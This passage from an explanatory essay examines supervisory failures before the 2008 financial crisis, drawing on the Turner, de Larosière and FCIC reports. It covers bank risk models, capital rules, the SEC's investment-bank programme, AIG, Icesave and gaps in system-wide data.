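The rule's stress tests also drew on past events, with suggested scenarios based on the stock market crash of 1987, the European currency crises of 1992 and 1993, and the fall in bond markets in 1994. De Larosière and colleagues found that banks' stress tests too often used mild or even wrong assumptions, and that no bank had expected lending between banks to freeze completely.

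### Why banks wanted to use their own models

There was a good case for using banks' models. A bank knows its own positions better than any official, and a crude table of risk weights encourages it to pick the riskiest asset in each category. Turner accepted this argument for ordinary loans. Basel I treated all mortgages alike, which made riskier mortgages more attractive to lenders, and he thought Basel II's finer distinctions might have prevented some of the bad lending if they had come into force ten years earlier. De Larosière and colleagues also thought Basel II would have helped, for example by requiring capital against the emergency credit lines that banks gave to off-balance-sheet companies.

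Basel II started too late for its new models for ordinary loans to be much to blame, but that reasoning does not apply to the VaR rule, which dated from 1996 and which Basel II kept unchanged.

The arrangement is weak because the bank gains from a low estimate. When the committee consulted on the VaR rule, some banks complained that a multiplier of 3 could remove any incentive to use a model. This complaint makes most sense if banks wanted to use models to lower their capital requirements. The committee kept the multiplier but gave banks more freedom elsewhere. For instance, it let them assume that gains in one type of market would partly offset losses in another, based on how the two had moved together in the past. Yet the committee noted in the rule text that during past upheavals such relationships had moved close to their extreme values for several days.

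Supervisors also let banks choose the type of model, how much data to use beyond the one-year minimum and, within limits, how heavily to weight recent days. In 2013 the Basel Committee published an exercise that tested how much such choices matter. A group of large international banks each used its own model to measure the risk of the same invented trading portfolios, and their figures differed widely. Some of the variation in capital requirements arose because supervisors had set different multipliers for different banks, and much of the rest came from the banks' modelling choices. The exercise took place after the crisis, so it does not show directly how far banks' models differed in 2007. But even under the stricter rules in force by then, a capital ratio still depended partly on which bank's model was used.

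### How little capital stood behind trading books

The FSA's review includes estimates from the annual reports of four unnamed banks for 2007:

| | Capital required for market risk, as a share of trading assets | Trading assets, as a share of all assets | Capital required for market risk, as a share of all required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 0.4% | 34% | 11% |
| Bank 2 | 0.4% | 28% | 7% |
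| Bank 3 | 0.1% | 57% | 4% |
| Bank 4 | 1.1% | 27% | 7% |

Bank 3 held more than half its assets in its trading book, but those assets accounted for only 4% of its capital requirement. A 0.1% fall in their value would have used up the capital required against them. At Bank 4, which had the highest requirement, a 1.1% fall would have done so. These figures somewhat overstate the banks' weakness, because some trading positions gain when others lose and because a bank can absorb trading losses with capital from elsewhere in its business. Still, the same rules required 8% capital against an ordinary company loan.

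That difference gave banks a reason to move assets into the trading book. Trading books were originally expected to hold assets that a bank could sell within ten days, such as government bonds and contracts in major currencies. Over the following decade, banks filled them with complicated credit products that were much harder to sell and would have needed more capital in the banking book, where banks put loans that they mean to keep. When buyers disappeared in 2007, prices fell much faster than the models had assumed, and ten days was far too short to sell these products.

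The Basel Committee accepted much of the criticism. Its *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) names the trading book as an important source of both losses and leverage, and attributes this mainly to rules that missed some key risks. One change required banks to calculate an additional VaR from a period of market stress. If the rough year in the example above were the stress period, the bank would have to hold £110 million on top of its £11 million, even while markets were calm. Turner expected the changes to more than triple the capital required for some banks' trading books. He also wanted a more radical review of what belongs in a trading book and whether regulators should rely on VaR at all.

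### Bear Stearns and the SEC's programme for investment banks

The large American investment banks provide the clearest case of a firm that met its model-based requirements and still collapsed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises securities firms in the United States, had supervised only these banks' broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that buy and sell securities for customers. In 2004, it set up a voluntary programme in which the parent company let the SEC supervise the whole group, and in return the broker-dealer could calculate its capital with mathematical models and scenario tests instead of the standard formula.

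The firms joined partly because the new method required less capital, and partly because a European rule would have restricted their business in Europe unless an American regulator supervised the whole group. The SEC was the main supervisor of five of them: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Each group had to keep capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and enough cash, or assets it could turn into cash, to last a year without unsecured loans (loans not backed by collateral).

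In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash, and lenders refused to lend to it even when it offered securities from US government agencies worth more than the loan. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided emergency money on Friday 14 March, and by Sunday the firm had agreed to sell itself to JP Morgan. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told Congress that the firm had been well capitalised and had appeared to have plenty of cash. The SEC's cash requirement had assumed that a firm would lose its unsecured loans, but Bear Stearns also lost secured loans, which were supposed to be safe.

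The SEC Office of Inspector General concluded in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) that the SEC's programme for supervising large investment banks had failed in its mission. Bear Stearns collapsed despite meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements, which cast doubt on the requirements themselves. The auditors did not recalculate the firm's figures or claim that the SEC's failings caused the collapse.

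The auditors found that SEC staff knew Bear Stearns had not formally reviewed its mortgage models on time, that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and that they worked so closely with the traders that their independence was in question. The firm had also been unable or unwilling to update its models as conditions changed. Its mortgage holdings grew for several years and exceeded its own internal limits, but the SEC did not make it reduce them. The auditors found no record that SEC staff had discussed with the firm what would happen if the mortgage market became illiquid while the mortgages themselves went bad.

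They also found that the SEC had admitted four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them. It then let the firms' internal auditors do risk-system checks that its rules assigned to outside auditors.

The auditors also raised the problem of two firms valuing the same contract differently. When two firms are on opposite sides of a contract, one firm's gain is the other's loss. If each uses its own estimate of the value, both can record a gain, and together they appear to have more capital than they do. An examiner who sees only one firm's books cannot notice this. The auditors recommended that the SEC make sure such differences in valuation did not inflate the two firms' combined capital.

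By the time the auditors reported, on 25 September 2008, the programme had almost no firms left. Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were about to become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC closed the programme the next day. According to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*, Cox said the previous six months had made it abundantly clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

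### Did the 2004 rule raise leverage?

According to a common account of the crisis, the 2004 rule removed a limit on the investment banks' debts, and they then borrowed far more. The SEC Office of Inspector General gives this account some support. Before the rule, a broker-dealer could meet its requirements by keeping its debts below 15 times its net capital, whereas the new programme set no limit on leverage. SEC staff knew that Bear Stearns had high leverage but did not ask the firm to reduce it.

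However, the older rule also let a broker-dealer choose to hold net capital of at least 2% of certain sums, mainly what its customers owed it. This test does not compare the firm's total debts with its capital, so a firm that used it was already outside the 15-to-1 limit. The older rule also applied only to the broker-dealer, not to the whole group, where much of the borrowing could take place. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division in charge of the programme, later denied that the new rule had removed any limit on the firms' leverage.

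The timing does not fit the common account well either. Turner found that leverage began to rise sharply at many banks from about 2003, but Bear Stearns joined the programme only in November 2005. Leverage also rose at large British banks, which were not in the programme. Turner did blame American rules for allowing the investment banks to grow as they did, but because the United States had never applied its leverage limit for bank holding companies to investment banks.

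The evidence therefore does not show that the 2004 rule caused the rise in leverage. It does support the more modest criticism that the SEC began supervising five highly indebted groups and judged them by a ratio that hid their debts. A firm can have capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets and still have leverage of 30 if the rules count its assets at a third of their value on average.

### Credit ratings as borrowed judgement

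Investors relied on credit ratings much as supervisors relied on banks' models. Regulators also relied on ratings, both in Basel II and in rules that allowed certain investors to buy only AAA-rated products, which increased demand for those products.

Ratings had a reasonable record for ordinary bonds, and Turner thought they had ranked borrowers fairly well by their chance of default until the agencies began to rate very complex products. De Larosière and colleagues found that the agencies' methods for rating securities made from subprime mortgages relied on too little historical data, did not account for the sharp fall in some lenders' standards, and underestimated how many borrowers would default together in a downturn.

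The last of these matters most for CDOs. Suppose that a CDO contains ten slices of mortgage securities, each with a 5% chance of failing, and that investors in the CDO's top slice lose money only if at least four fail. If the failures are independent, those investors have about a one in 1,000 chance of losing money. If all ten depend on American house prices and fail together, the chance is one in 20. Each of the ten is as risky as before, but the top slice of the CDO is about fifty times riskier. As with VaR, the estimate that assumed independence was wrong because it ignored what the parts had in common.

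Rating agencies also had a motive to be generous, since the company selling the securities paid for the rating. De Larosière and colleagues reported that sellers discussed with an agency which structure would earn which rating, and shopped around for the top rating, AAA. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's, one of the main agencies, gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received that rating in 2006.

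Even an accurate rating estimates only the chance that the borrower will fail to pay. It does not forecast the price at which a bank can sell the security next month, or whether anyone will want to buy it. Turner wanted agencies and regulators to make this clear to investors. He also wanted regulators to supervise the agencies and to reconsider the use of ratings for complex products in Basel II. De Larosière and colleagues emphasised that investors should not accept a rating without understanding the basis for it. But investors used ratings because judging a CDO themselves was difficult and expensive, and many would have had no good alternative except not to buy.

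The same difficulty arose inside the banks. Turner observed that complicated mathematics made it harder for directors to judge how much risk their bank was taking, and that the models gave them false comfort about plain warning signs such as very fast growth. De Larosière and colleagues noted that many board members did not properly understand the models, even though Basel II required more of them. The group wanted future rules to rely more on the judgement of supervisors, directors and managers, but did not explain how a supervisor could use that judgement to overrule a bank that had more staff, better data and a model showing low risk.

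### A leverage limit as a backstop

Turner proposed adding a limit on leverage with no adjustment for risk, which would need very little judgement. He gave two reasons for the limit, which would be unnecessary if regulators could measure risk well. Assets that seem safe because they are easy to sell can become very hard to sell in a crisis, and the size of a bank's holdings then determines how much trouble the bank causes. Regulators may also give way a little at a time when they negotiate with banks over models.

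Canada already limited assets to 20 times capital. For the £1 billion position in the example, that limit would require £50 million of capital. The limit makes no difference after a rough year, when the VaR rule requires £110 million. After a calm year, when VaR is likely to be misleading, the rule requires only £11 million and the limit adds £39 million. The £50 million would still not cover the £100 million loss.

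De Larosière and colleagues were less keen on the idea. They wrote that Basel II was an improvement on earlier leverage ratios, which had failed to deal with business that banks kept off their balance sheets. The objection is serious because a limit on recorded assets gives a bank a reason to move assets off its balance sheet. Turner partly met it by proposing that the ratio cover derivatives and that regulators treat off-balance-sheet companies as part of the bank wherever they created real risk for it. Without these additions, a leverage limit before 2007 might have led banks to set up more SIVs.

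A leverage limit has two other drawbacks. It counts a government bond and a subprime CDO the same, so a bank at its limit can raise its expected profit by swapping the first for the second. This is why Turner wanted to keep the risk-based rules as well. In a slump, banks already at the limit all have to sell at once, like the twenty banks in the earlier example, so the limit works best together with the extra capital that Turner wanted banks to build up in booms. The Basel Committee later added a leverage ratio to its international standards. Its minimum, capital of 3% of a bank's total exposures, allows leverage of about 33, well above the Canadian limit that Turner had cited.

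## Agencies that each watched one part of the system

A sound measure of a firm's risk helps only if some agency is responsible for acting on it. Before 2008, dozens of agencies shared the oversight of finance, and people often say they worked in silos. That criticism covers three problems with different remedies. A task can belong to no agency, a firm can choose the most lenient agency, and a bank can operate in many countries while each supervisor's powers stop at the border.

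### Underlap in Britain

In Britain, the Bank of England set interest rates and had overall responsibility for financial stability, while the FSA supervised the firms. Turner wrote in the FSA's review that the Bank concentrated on interest rates, because it had an inflation target to meet, and the FSA concentrated on single firms. He said the Bank's staff did some excellent work on dangers to the financial system for its regular *Financial Stability Review*, but nobody changed interest rates or bank rules to offset those dangers. Paul Tucker, who became the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said the problem was "underlap" rather than overlap, meaning a task that no agency was responsible for.

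The neglected task began with noticing that banks were lending much more and funding it with short-term market loans. The next steps were to judge whether this threatened the whole system and to choose a remedy, such as more capital at every bank. The last was to order the banks to comply. The Bank's staff could take the first step and the FSA had the power to take the last, but neither was responsible for the steps in between.

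The Bank could have raised interest rates to slow lending, but that was hard to justify under an inflation target while consumer prices were rising slowly. De Larosière and colleagues described the same difficulty in other countries. Central banks, above all in the United States, saw no need to tighten policy because surplus money was pushing up the prices of assets, not of goods and services. The group also found plenty of comment on worrying trends, but no mechanism to ensure that anyone acted on it.

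### Firms that could choose their supervisor

In the United States, by contrast, several agencies did much the same work, and a firm could often change its supervisor by changing its legal form. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the government had let firms pick their preferred regulators in "a race to the weakest supervisor".

Countrywide Financial, a giant mortgage lender, is the best-known case. In 2007 it became a thrift, a type of savings institution that mainly makes home loans, and so moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The economist Dean Baker wrote in *Post Uncovers Countrywide's Regulator Shopping* that the company did this to get less scrutiny of its lending. Appelbaum and Nakashima of the *Washington Post* found in *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky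 practices* (2008) that the OTS had promised more flexible oversight of Countrywide's mortgages. The OTS was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and competed with other agencies for the largest of them. In 2008 the government seized three of the largest firms under its supervision, including IndyMac and Washington Mutual.

Countrywide switched supervisors in the spring of 2007, after American lending standards had been falling for about two years, so the switch cannot explain the loans it had already made. The possibility of switching may have mattered more, because an agency that depends on fees has a reason to go easy on a large bank that might leave. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* makes this charge against both the OTS and the OCC. The Center is a campaign group that wanted Congress to create a separate consumer agency, and it is hard to count the orders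 that a supervisor decided not to give.

In January 2008, Federal Reserve staff tried to find out why no investment bank had chosen the Fed to supervise its whole group. They interviewed five firms that the Fed supervised and four that had chosen the SEC's voluntary programme. The main reason, according to Fortune's *Fed takes a flogging in FCIC report* (2011), was the "comprehensiveness" of the Fed's approach compared with that of the OTS or the SEC. This answer reflects well on the Fed, whose own staff conducted the interviews, but it is also consistent with how firms behaved.

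Competition between agencies could also stop one of them from correcting another. Washington Mutual had two federal supervisors, the OTS and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which would have to repay insured depositors if the bank failed. According to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*, an April 2011 report by Senate staff found that the OTS had not supervised Washington Mutual adequately and had resisted the FDIC's attempts to do so.

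Firms' ability to choose their supervisor explains only part of the crisis, however. The Commission also blamed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other regulators for failing to restrain Citigroup, which several federal agencies were watching at once. British banks also failed, though the FSA supervised all of them.

### AIG and the agency that supervised its savings bank

The insurer AIG became the standard example of a gap in supervision between agencies. At the end of 2007 it had assets of $1 trillion and worked in 130 countries. In 1999 the OTS gave it a licence for a savings bank, or thrift, which opened the next year and came to hold $1.1 billion, about a thousandth of the group's assets. Under American law at the time, the agency that supervised a thrift also supervised the company that owned it, so the OTS became the supervisor of the whole AIG group.

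The danger lay in two other parts of AIG. A subsidiary called AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, many of which insured the top slices of CDOs made from subprime mortgages against default. AIG guaranteed everything the subsidiary owed, so its promises carried AIG's AAA rating. The subsidiary decided to stop selling these swaps in December 2005 because it saw mortgage standards falling, but by then it had commitments of $80 billion. It had to hand over collateral if AIG was downgraded or if the securities lost value.

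Meanwhile, AIG's insurance companies were lending out their bonds in return for cash. They had to repay or renew most of this cash about every two weeks, yet they invested much of it in mortgage securities with far longer lives. This portfolio peaked at $90 billion. AIG was thus exposed to American housing in two ways, and in both cases its partners could demand cash at short notice.

Insurance regulators had approved the agreements under which AIG lent the bonds, while the OTS supervised Financial Products. According to *September 2008*, the chapter on AIG's rescue in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, New York's former insurance superintendent, Eric Dinallo, testified that AIG's disputes over collateral for the swaps had made it harder to wind down the bond lending in an orderly way. He said the disputes had also led the firms on the other side to demand their cash sooner.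 Insurance regulators also stopped AIG's insurance companies from passing cash freely to the parent. The rule was sound protection for policyholders, but it left the parent short of money while its subsidiaries had plenty.

The OTS was the only agency that looked at the whole AIG group. In *Statement of Michael E. Finn*, Finn (2010) defended the agency before a congressional panel. He had helped set up its supervision of AIG and later became a regional director there. He argued that Congress had given the OTS power over parent companies to protect the thrifts they owned. AIG's savings bank had no dealings with Financial Products, and the OTS had never been responsible for judging what AIG's failure would do to the economy. About 85% of AIG, measured by allocated capital, was in companies that other agencies supervised, and the law required the OTS to rely on those agencies where it could.

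Much of this defence is fair, because no American agency had the job of assessing how AIG's failure would affect other firms. European banks had bought swaps from AIG partly to lower their capital requirements. According to the Commission, staff at the New York Fed calculated that AIG's failure would force those banks to find billions in extra capital.

But a supervisor who cared only about AIG would still have wanted to know whether it could meet its own promises. Finn explained that OTS examiners rated the capital, structure, risk management, earnings and liquidity of the whole group. The OTS had also spent years persuading European officials that it could supervise all of AIG, because an EU directive required foreign financial groups in Europe to have an equivalent supervisor at home for the entire group. It promised continuous on-site reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries, and in January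 2007 it learned that it had won recognition. Finn pointed out that this brought no new powers under American law, but European supervisors had reason to believe that someone in the United States was watching the whole of AIG.

In July 2007, OTS examiners made a limited review of the swaps at AIG's Financial Products unit, concluded that the risk was too small to measure, and put off a closer look. A week later, Goldman Sachs sent AIG its first demand for collateral. AIG had been publishing the total value of its swaps in its annual reports, but John Reich, the former OTS director, told the Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" what AIG owed on them.

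The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had no authority over AIG, but in August 2008 its staff asked the OTS about the firm. The OTS was "generally comfortable" with AIG's cash position and confident it could raise more. A New York Fed analyst, Kevin Coffey, disagreed. He listed the losses on bond lending, the collateral AIG had already posted, the further collateral it would owe after a downgrade, and how little emergency credit it had. On 16 September the New York Fed lent AIG $85 billion.

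Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, and members of Congress at first blamed AIG's collapse on a regulatory gap, saying that hundreds of regulators had missed the danger because none of them watched the whole company. That account changed at a congressional hearing in March 2009, according to a radio report carried by LAist, when Scott Polakoff, the acting director of the OTS, spoke up as the official who had been in charge. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, quoted him as saying, "We in 2004 should have taken an entirely different approach." AIG is a weaker example of underlap than its reputation suggests, because an agency had the job of overseeing the group, claimed that role in Europe, and did it badly.

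It is also unclear whether AIG was shopping for a lenient regulator. Financial Products was selling derivatives long before the OTS began supervising AIG, and the group came under a federal supervisor only because it opened a small savings bank. Turner nevertheless thought AIG showed what can go wrong when separate agencies supervise banks and insurers. A firm inside an insurance group can sell what is in effect bank risk without being subject to bank capital rules.

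### Banks that crossed borders

A bank licensed in one country of the European single market could open branches in any other. The home supervisor judged whether the whole bank was sound, and the host supervisor, in the country of the branch, had to accept that judgement. Icelandic banks had the same right because Iceland, though outside the EU, takes part in the single market.

Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, collected savings in Britain over the internet through a branch that traded as Icesave. When the bank collapsed in October 2008, British savers had about £4.5 billion in it. The FSA had only limited powers over the branch's cash and none over the bank's solvency. Iceland's deposit insurance covered the first €20,887 of each account, and a British scheme that Landsbanki had joined topped this up to £50,000.

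Iceland's government said that it could not immediately pay its deposit-guarantee scheme's share. To keep savers calm, the British authorities paid everyone in full, including £800 million that neither scheme covered. They took on the cost of a failure that they had almost no power to prevent. Iceland was responsible for supervising the bank, but it had too few supervisors to keep the bank sound and too little money to rescue it, and the losses fell largely on people abroad.

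Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy showed the same weakness in trading between banks. The FSA had relied on American supervisors to judge whether Lehman was sound, and had allowed such firms to move cash freely between their companies in different countries because it was efficient. After Lehman ran into trouble, American officials considered American interests when deciding whether to save it. Turner quoted Mervyn King, the Bank of England's governor, as saying that global banks are "global in life, but national in death". Lehman's creditors had to claim against the particular company that owed them money, under the bankruptcy law of that company's country.

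De Larosière and colleagues found that a host supervisor who doubted the home supervisor's judgement had no effective way to challenge it. The EU had committees of national supervisors for banks, insurers and securities markets, whose members had begun to review one another's work, but these reviews were ineffective. The committees had few staff and no legal power to make decisions. During the crisis they could not agree on common measures even for short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price.

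National supervisors also had different powers. Only ten of the EU's insurance supervisors could approve a firm's internal risk model, only six could raise a firm's capital requirement, and two could not grant licences. Even if supervisors had agreed about a danger, these differences would have made it hard for them to treat firms equally.

The group said that as the crisis developed, too many supervisors would not speak openly and early about weaknesses in the firms they supervised, which damaged trust between them. Confidentiality laws explain part of this silence. Supervisors may also have feared that a host-country supervisor who heard bad news would demand that the bank keep cash in that country, which could cause the bank to fail. It is hard to make supervisors more open just by asking, because silence protects their own banks in the short run.

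### What the inquiries proposed

The American commissioners made no proposals, but Congress reduced banks' choice of regulator in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act required the OCC to absorb the OTS by July 2011, as HousingWire's *Senate subcommittee recommends complete dismantling of OTS* explains. Banks could no longer play those two agencies off against each other, although they could still choose between a national and a state licence.

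For Britain, Turner wanted the Bank and the FSA to analyse the whole system together, and he set out three ways to divide the decisions. In the first, the Bank would judge the dangers and write formally to the FSA, which would choose its response and explain it. In the second, the Bank could also order the FSA to take particular measures. In the third, a joint committee of the two agencies would judge the dangers and decide what to do. Turner saw attractions in the joint committee, but he thought no arrangement would work unless senior staff from both agencies regularly went through the evidence together.

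De Larosière and colleagues proposed a new European Systemic Risk Council to watch the whole financial system and issue warnings. National supervisors would have to send it information and respond to its warnings. Three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities, would replace the weak committees. National supervisors would still examine firms day to day, but the European authority could make a binding decision when home and host supervisors disagreed about a cross-border bank. It could also fine a national supervisor that ignored its rulings and, in exceptional cases, temporarily take over that supervisor's duties.

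Turner also wanted a European body that could write rules and check national supervisors, but he wanted host countries to be able to protect themselves too, for instance by requiring a foreign bank to set up a local company with its own capital, or by limiting the savings it could collect. De Larosière's group feared that, if no one could settle their disputes, countries would start restricting branches, which it called a major step backwards for the single market. Local capital would have protected Icesave's customers, but money locked up in one country cannot help a bank that runs short in another, as AIG's parent company found with its insurance subsidiaries.

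Both reports also recommended supervisory colleges, which are regular meetings of all the agencies that oversee one international firm. AIG already had one. According to Finn, from 2006 the OTS held a yearly meeting of foreign and American state regulators, where they could question the company and then talk in a session for supervisors alone. The meetings did not prevent the collapse. The members could share only what they knew, and the OTS had not understood the swaps.

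### Why the group kept the European Central Bank away from individual banks

Some people, including representatives of the European Central Bank (ECB), suggested that the ECB should supervise Europe's cross-border banks. De Larosière's group rejected the idea. The ECB's main task was to keep prices stable, and supervision might interfere with that. Rescuing a bank usually takes taxpayers' money, so the ECB would have to work closely with finance ministries, which could put pressure on it and threaten its independence. It would also have to deal with many ministries and supervisors, and some of the central banks in its system had no supervisory role at home.

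The ECB's limited legal reach was another difficulty, because it did not set interest rates for EU countries outside the euro and the EU treaty barred it from dealing with insurers. The group thought a supervisor who could not look at insurance would miss insurance business that did the same thing as banking. AIG's collapse five months earlier is good evidence for that argument.

The refusal risked repeating Britain's underlap on a larger scale, because central bankers would look for dangers while other agencies kept the powers over banks. The group tried to close the gap by making responses to warnings compulsory. But if a national supervisor responded badly, the risk council could only tell the chairman of the Economic and Financial Committee, a body of finance ministry and central bank officials. The chairman could then seek further action.

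The council's membership had a similar weakness. Twenty-nine of its 33 members would come from the ECB and the national central banks. The head of an agency like the FSA, which held the powers over Britain's banks, would attend only if the Bank of England's governor gave up his seat for that meeting.

The EU set up the risk board and the three authorities in 2011, largely along these lines. In 2014, after another banking crisis in the euro area, the ECB took over direct supervision of the area's largest banks, which the group had advised against.

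### Britain's single supervisor

If divided agencies were the main cause of the failure, countries with fewer divisions should have done better. Britain is a hard case for that theory. The FSA covered the whole of finance, and checked how firms treated their customers as well as whether they were sound. A British bank could not switch to a softer regulator, and no separate insurance regulator stood in the way of a view of the whole group. Turner compared other arrangements in the FSA's review:

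| Country | Who supervised banks for soundness | Position of the banks by March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Several agencies, including the central bank | Failures and large rescues |
| Britain | One agency for all of finance, separate from the central bank | Failures and large rescues |
| Spain | The central bank | Less affected so far |
| Canada | One agency for all of finance, separate from the central bank | Less affected so far |

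Turner found no link between a country's supervisory structure and its success, since Britain and Canada had nearly the same structure and very different results. A sample of four countries is enough to show that merging agencies does not by itself prevent a crisis, but too small to show which structure is best.

The FSA's wide remit may even have done some harm. Turner thought it had focused too much on how banks treated customers and too little on whether they were sound. Customer problems bring complaints every week, but regulators can easily put off dealing with a danger to the whole system in good years. Canada's agency dealt only with soundness, which is one difference between two otherwise similar systems. Moving bank supervision into the central bank creates a different risk, that supervisors become lax because they expect their colleagues to lend to any bank that runs short of cash.

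A merger would also have left the officials' beliefs unchanged. A joint committee of the Bank and the FSA might well have shared the general belief that securitisation had made finance safer, so Turner suggested bringing in outside academics to argue against the accepted view. Separate agencies sometimes provided this challenge without planning to, as the New York Fed did over AIG and the FDIC did over Washington Mutual. In both cases the more worried agency lacked the authority to impose its view, but it could not have formed that view if the two had been a single agency with a single opinion.

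## The system-wide data that supervisors lacked

Before 2008, no agency had the data needed to monitor the whole financial system. De Larosière and colleagues thought that supervisors frequently lacked information on how much borrowing had built up worldwide. In some cases supervisors did not insist on getting it, or got it too late, and they did not seem to share it properly with their counterparts abroad. The American evidence shows that officials also misread publicly available data.

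These failures need different remedies. If nobody collects a figure, an agency needs the legal power to demand it. If a firm already has the figure, an official has to ask for it, and if another agency has it, the two agencies need an agreement to share it. Collecting more data does not help an official who has the right figure but draws the wrong conclusion.

### Markets that nobody had to report on

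A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Many firms agree these contracts directly with each other, or "over the counter", rather than on an exchange. In 2000 Congress exempted most of this market from regulation. *March to August 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, explains that firms then had no duty to report their contracts and that no agency was responsible for overseeing them. The OCC published figures for commercial banks and their holding companies, but it collected none from the large investment banks or from insurers such as AIG, which were also major dealers. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley began to report their holdings only after they became bank holding companies in September 2008.

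The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, did publish worldwide totals twice a year, but these did not show who owed whom. A dealer usually offsets each contract with another, so a dealer that is owed €10 million by a hedge fund probably owes about €10 million to some other firm. If the hedge fund fails, the dealer still has to pay that firm, even though its position looked balanced. To foresee the dealer's loss, a supervisor would have to trace debts from firm to firm.

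Repo lending also grew very fast without any single regulator overseeing it, as the former Treasury secretary Henry Paulson told the Commission. In "tri-party" repo, a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender, holding the securities and moving the cash. JP Morgan did this for Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch, and BNY Mellon for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Each morning the clearing bank returned the lenders' cash, then financed the investment bank itself until new overnight loans arrived in the evening. An end-of-day balance sheet would not have included this daytime loan.

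Jamie Dimon, JP Morgan's chief executive, said he had not been fully aware of the risks of this business until Bear Stearns ran into trouble. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010) includes a July 2008 email in which a Federal Reserve official warned that if Lehman filed for bankruptcy during the day, JP Morgan would be stuck with $200 billion of secured loans to it.

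Banks also kept risks in companies off their balance sheets, which Basel I had encouraged. De Larosière and colleagues found that European supervisors had missed how much complex credit some banks had built up, often in such companies. In the US, Citigroup had promised to buy short-term notes issued by some CDOs if other buyers disappeared. The OCC looked at these promises while checking that the bank was complying with an earlier enforcement action, but according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission it did not examine how risky they were.

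### How risk could gather out of sight

Securitisation and credit derivatives were supposed to spread losses across many investors. De Larosière and colleagues concluded that nobody could verify whether these instruments had done so or had moved the risk to less visible parts of the system.

An invented example shows why a single bank's return could not settle this. Five banks each hold €100 million of mortgage securities and have €8 million of capital. All five insure their securities with the same insurer, which has €50 million of capital. Each bank reports that its mortgage risk is fully insured, so the five returns together show no uninsured exposure.

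A careful examiner at one bank might also check the insurer. If the securities lost 20% of their value, the insurer would owe this bank €20 million, and it has €50 million. But it would owe the five banks €100 million in total and could pay only half, so each bank would lose €10 million and all five would be insolvent. The examiner could discover this only with the other four banks' returns, and only if those returns named the insurer in a way that allowed a match.

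AIG was in roughly this insurer's position, as were the "monolines", specialist insurers that had guaranteed hundreds of billions of dollars of securities. When rating agencies downgraded the monolines, everything they had guaranteed lost some value, including the bonds of American towns and cities.

Leverage could also build up unseen. Suppose a hedge fund has €10 million of its own money and borrows €40 million to buy the bottom slice of a €500 million pool of mortgages. That slice takes the first €50 million of losses. The fund reports leverage of 5, which looks modest. But if the mortgages lose 2% of their value, the fund loses all its capital, as it would if it had bought the whole pool with leverage of 50.

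Adding up such layers would require a consolidated balance sheet of the whole financial system, which would cancel out what financial firms owe one another and show how much capital ultimately stands behind lending to households and companies. In a footnote to the FSA's review, Turner called such a balance sheet impossibly difficult to produce. If he was right, supervisors can hope to map the largest exposures and the links between the biggest firms, but they will always miss some leverage.

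Lenders didn't know where the losses were either, and this made the crisis worse. An overnight loan of €100 at 5% a year earns about 1.4 cents. If a lender thinks that one bank in twenty is insolvent and cannot tell which, 1.4 cents is poor compensation for the risk, and the safest course is to stop lending to all twenty. De Larosière and colleagues described a similar effect on a larger scale. From July 2007, uncertainty about the size and location of the losses undermined investors' confidence, and distrust spread further the longer the true figures took to emerge.

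### Lehman's derivatives

Supervisors could have asked firms for much of the missing information, but they were slow to do so and then feared the effect of asking. Lehman Brothers is the best-documented case. Investment banks published the number of their over-the-counter derivatives, their total exposure and an estimate of market value, but not the terms or the names of their counterparties. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission pointed out that nobody outside Lehman could therefore know who would be owed how much, or when, if it failed.

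After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the SEC put staff into the four remaining large investment banks. This gave them good information on repo lending. A New York Fed memo of 11 July divided $236.5 billion of Lehman's American repo collateral into 17 types, using two-day-old figures from Lehman's own systems. It showed that $23.6 billion of the collateral was of kinds the Fed did not accept in its emergency lending to dealers.

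Derivatives were harder. On 8 August, Patrick Parkinson, a senior researcher at the Federal Reserve Board, circulated a plan for a possible Lehman failure. Under the plan, officials would identify the activities whose collapse could do serious damage, gather more information about them and look for ways to limit the harm. The Fed had only begun to work out what would happen if Lehman's trading partners all closed their derivatives contracts.

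Parkinson considered bringing together senior people from the main trading firms to prepare for the default of a large dealer. Steven Shafran, a Treasury adviser, replied that this would make sense in a calmer market, but that asking now could signal concern and make matters worse. Parkinson worried that without more information they would have no sensible plan.

On 15 August, a month before Lehman went bankrupt, a New York Fed official reported that colleagues had met Lehman to ask about its derivatives. The meeting had "caused a stir", and they had had to assure Lehman that their questions were not about it alone. They still needed more information. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, New York Fed officials were also very reluctant to ask for Lehman's master agreements, each of which set the terms for all its trades with a particular firm, because they thought the request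 would send a "huge negative signal".

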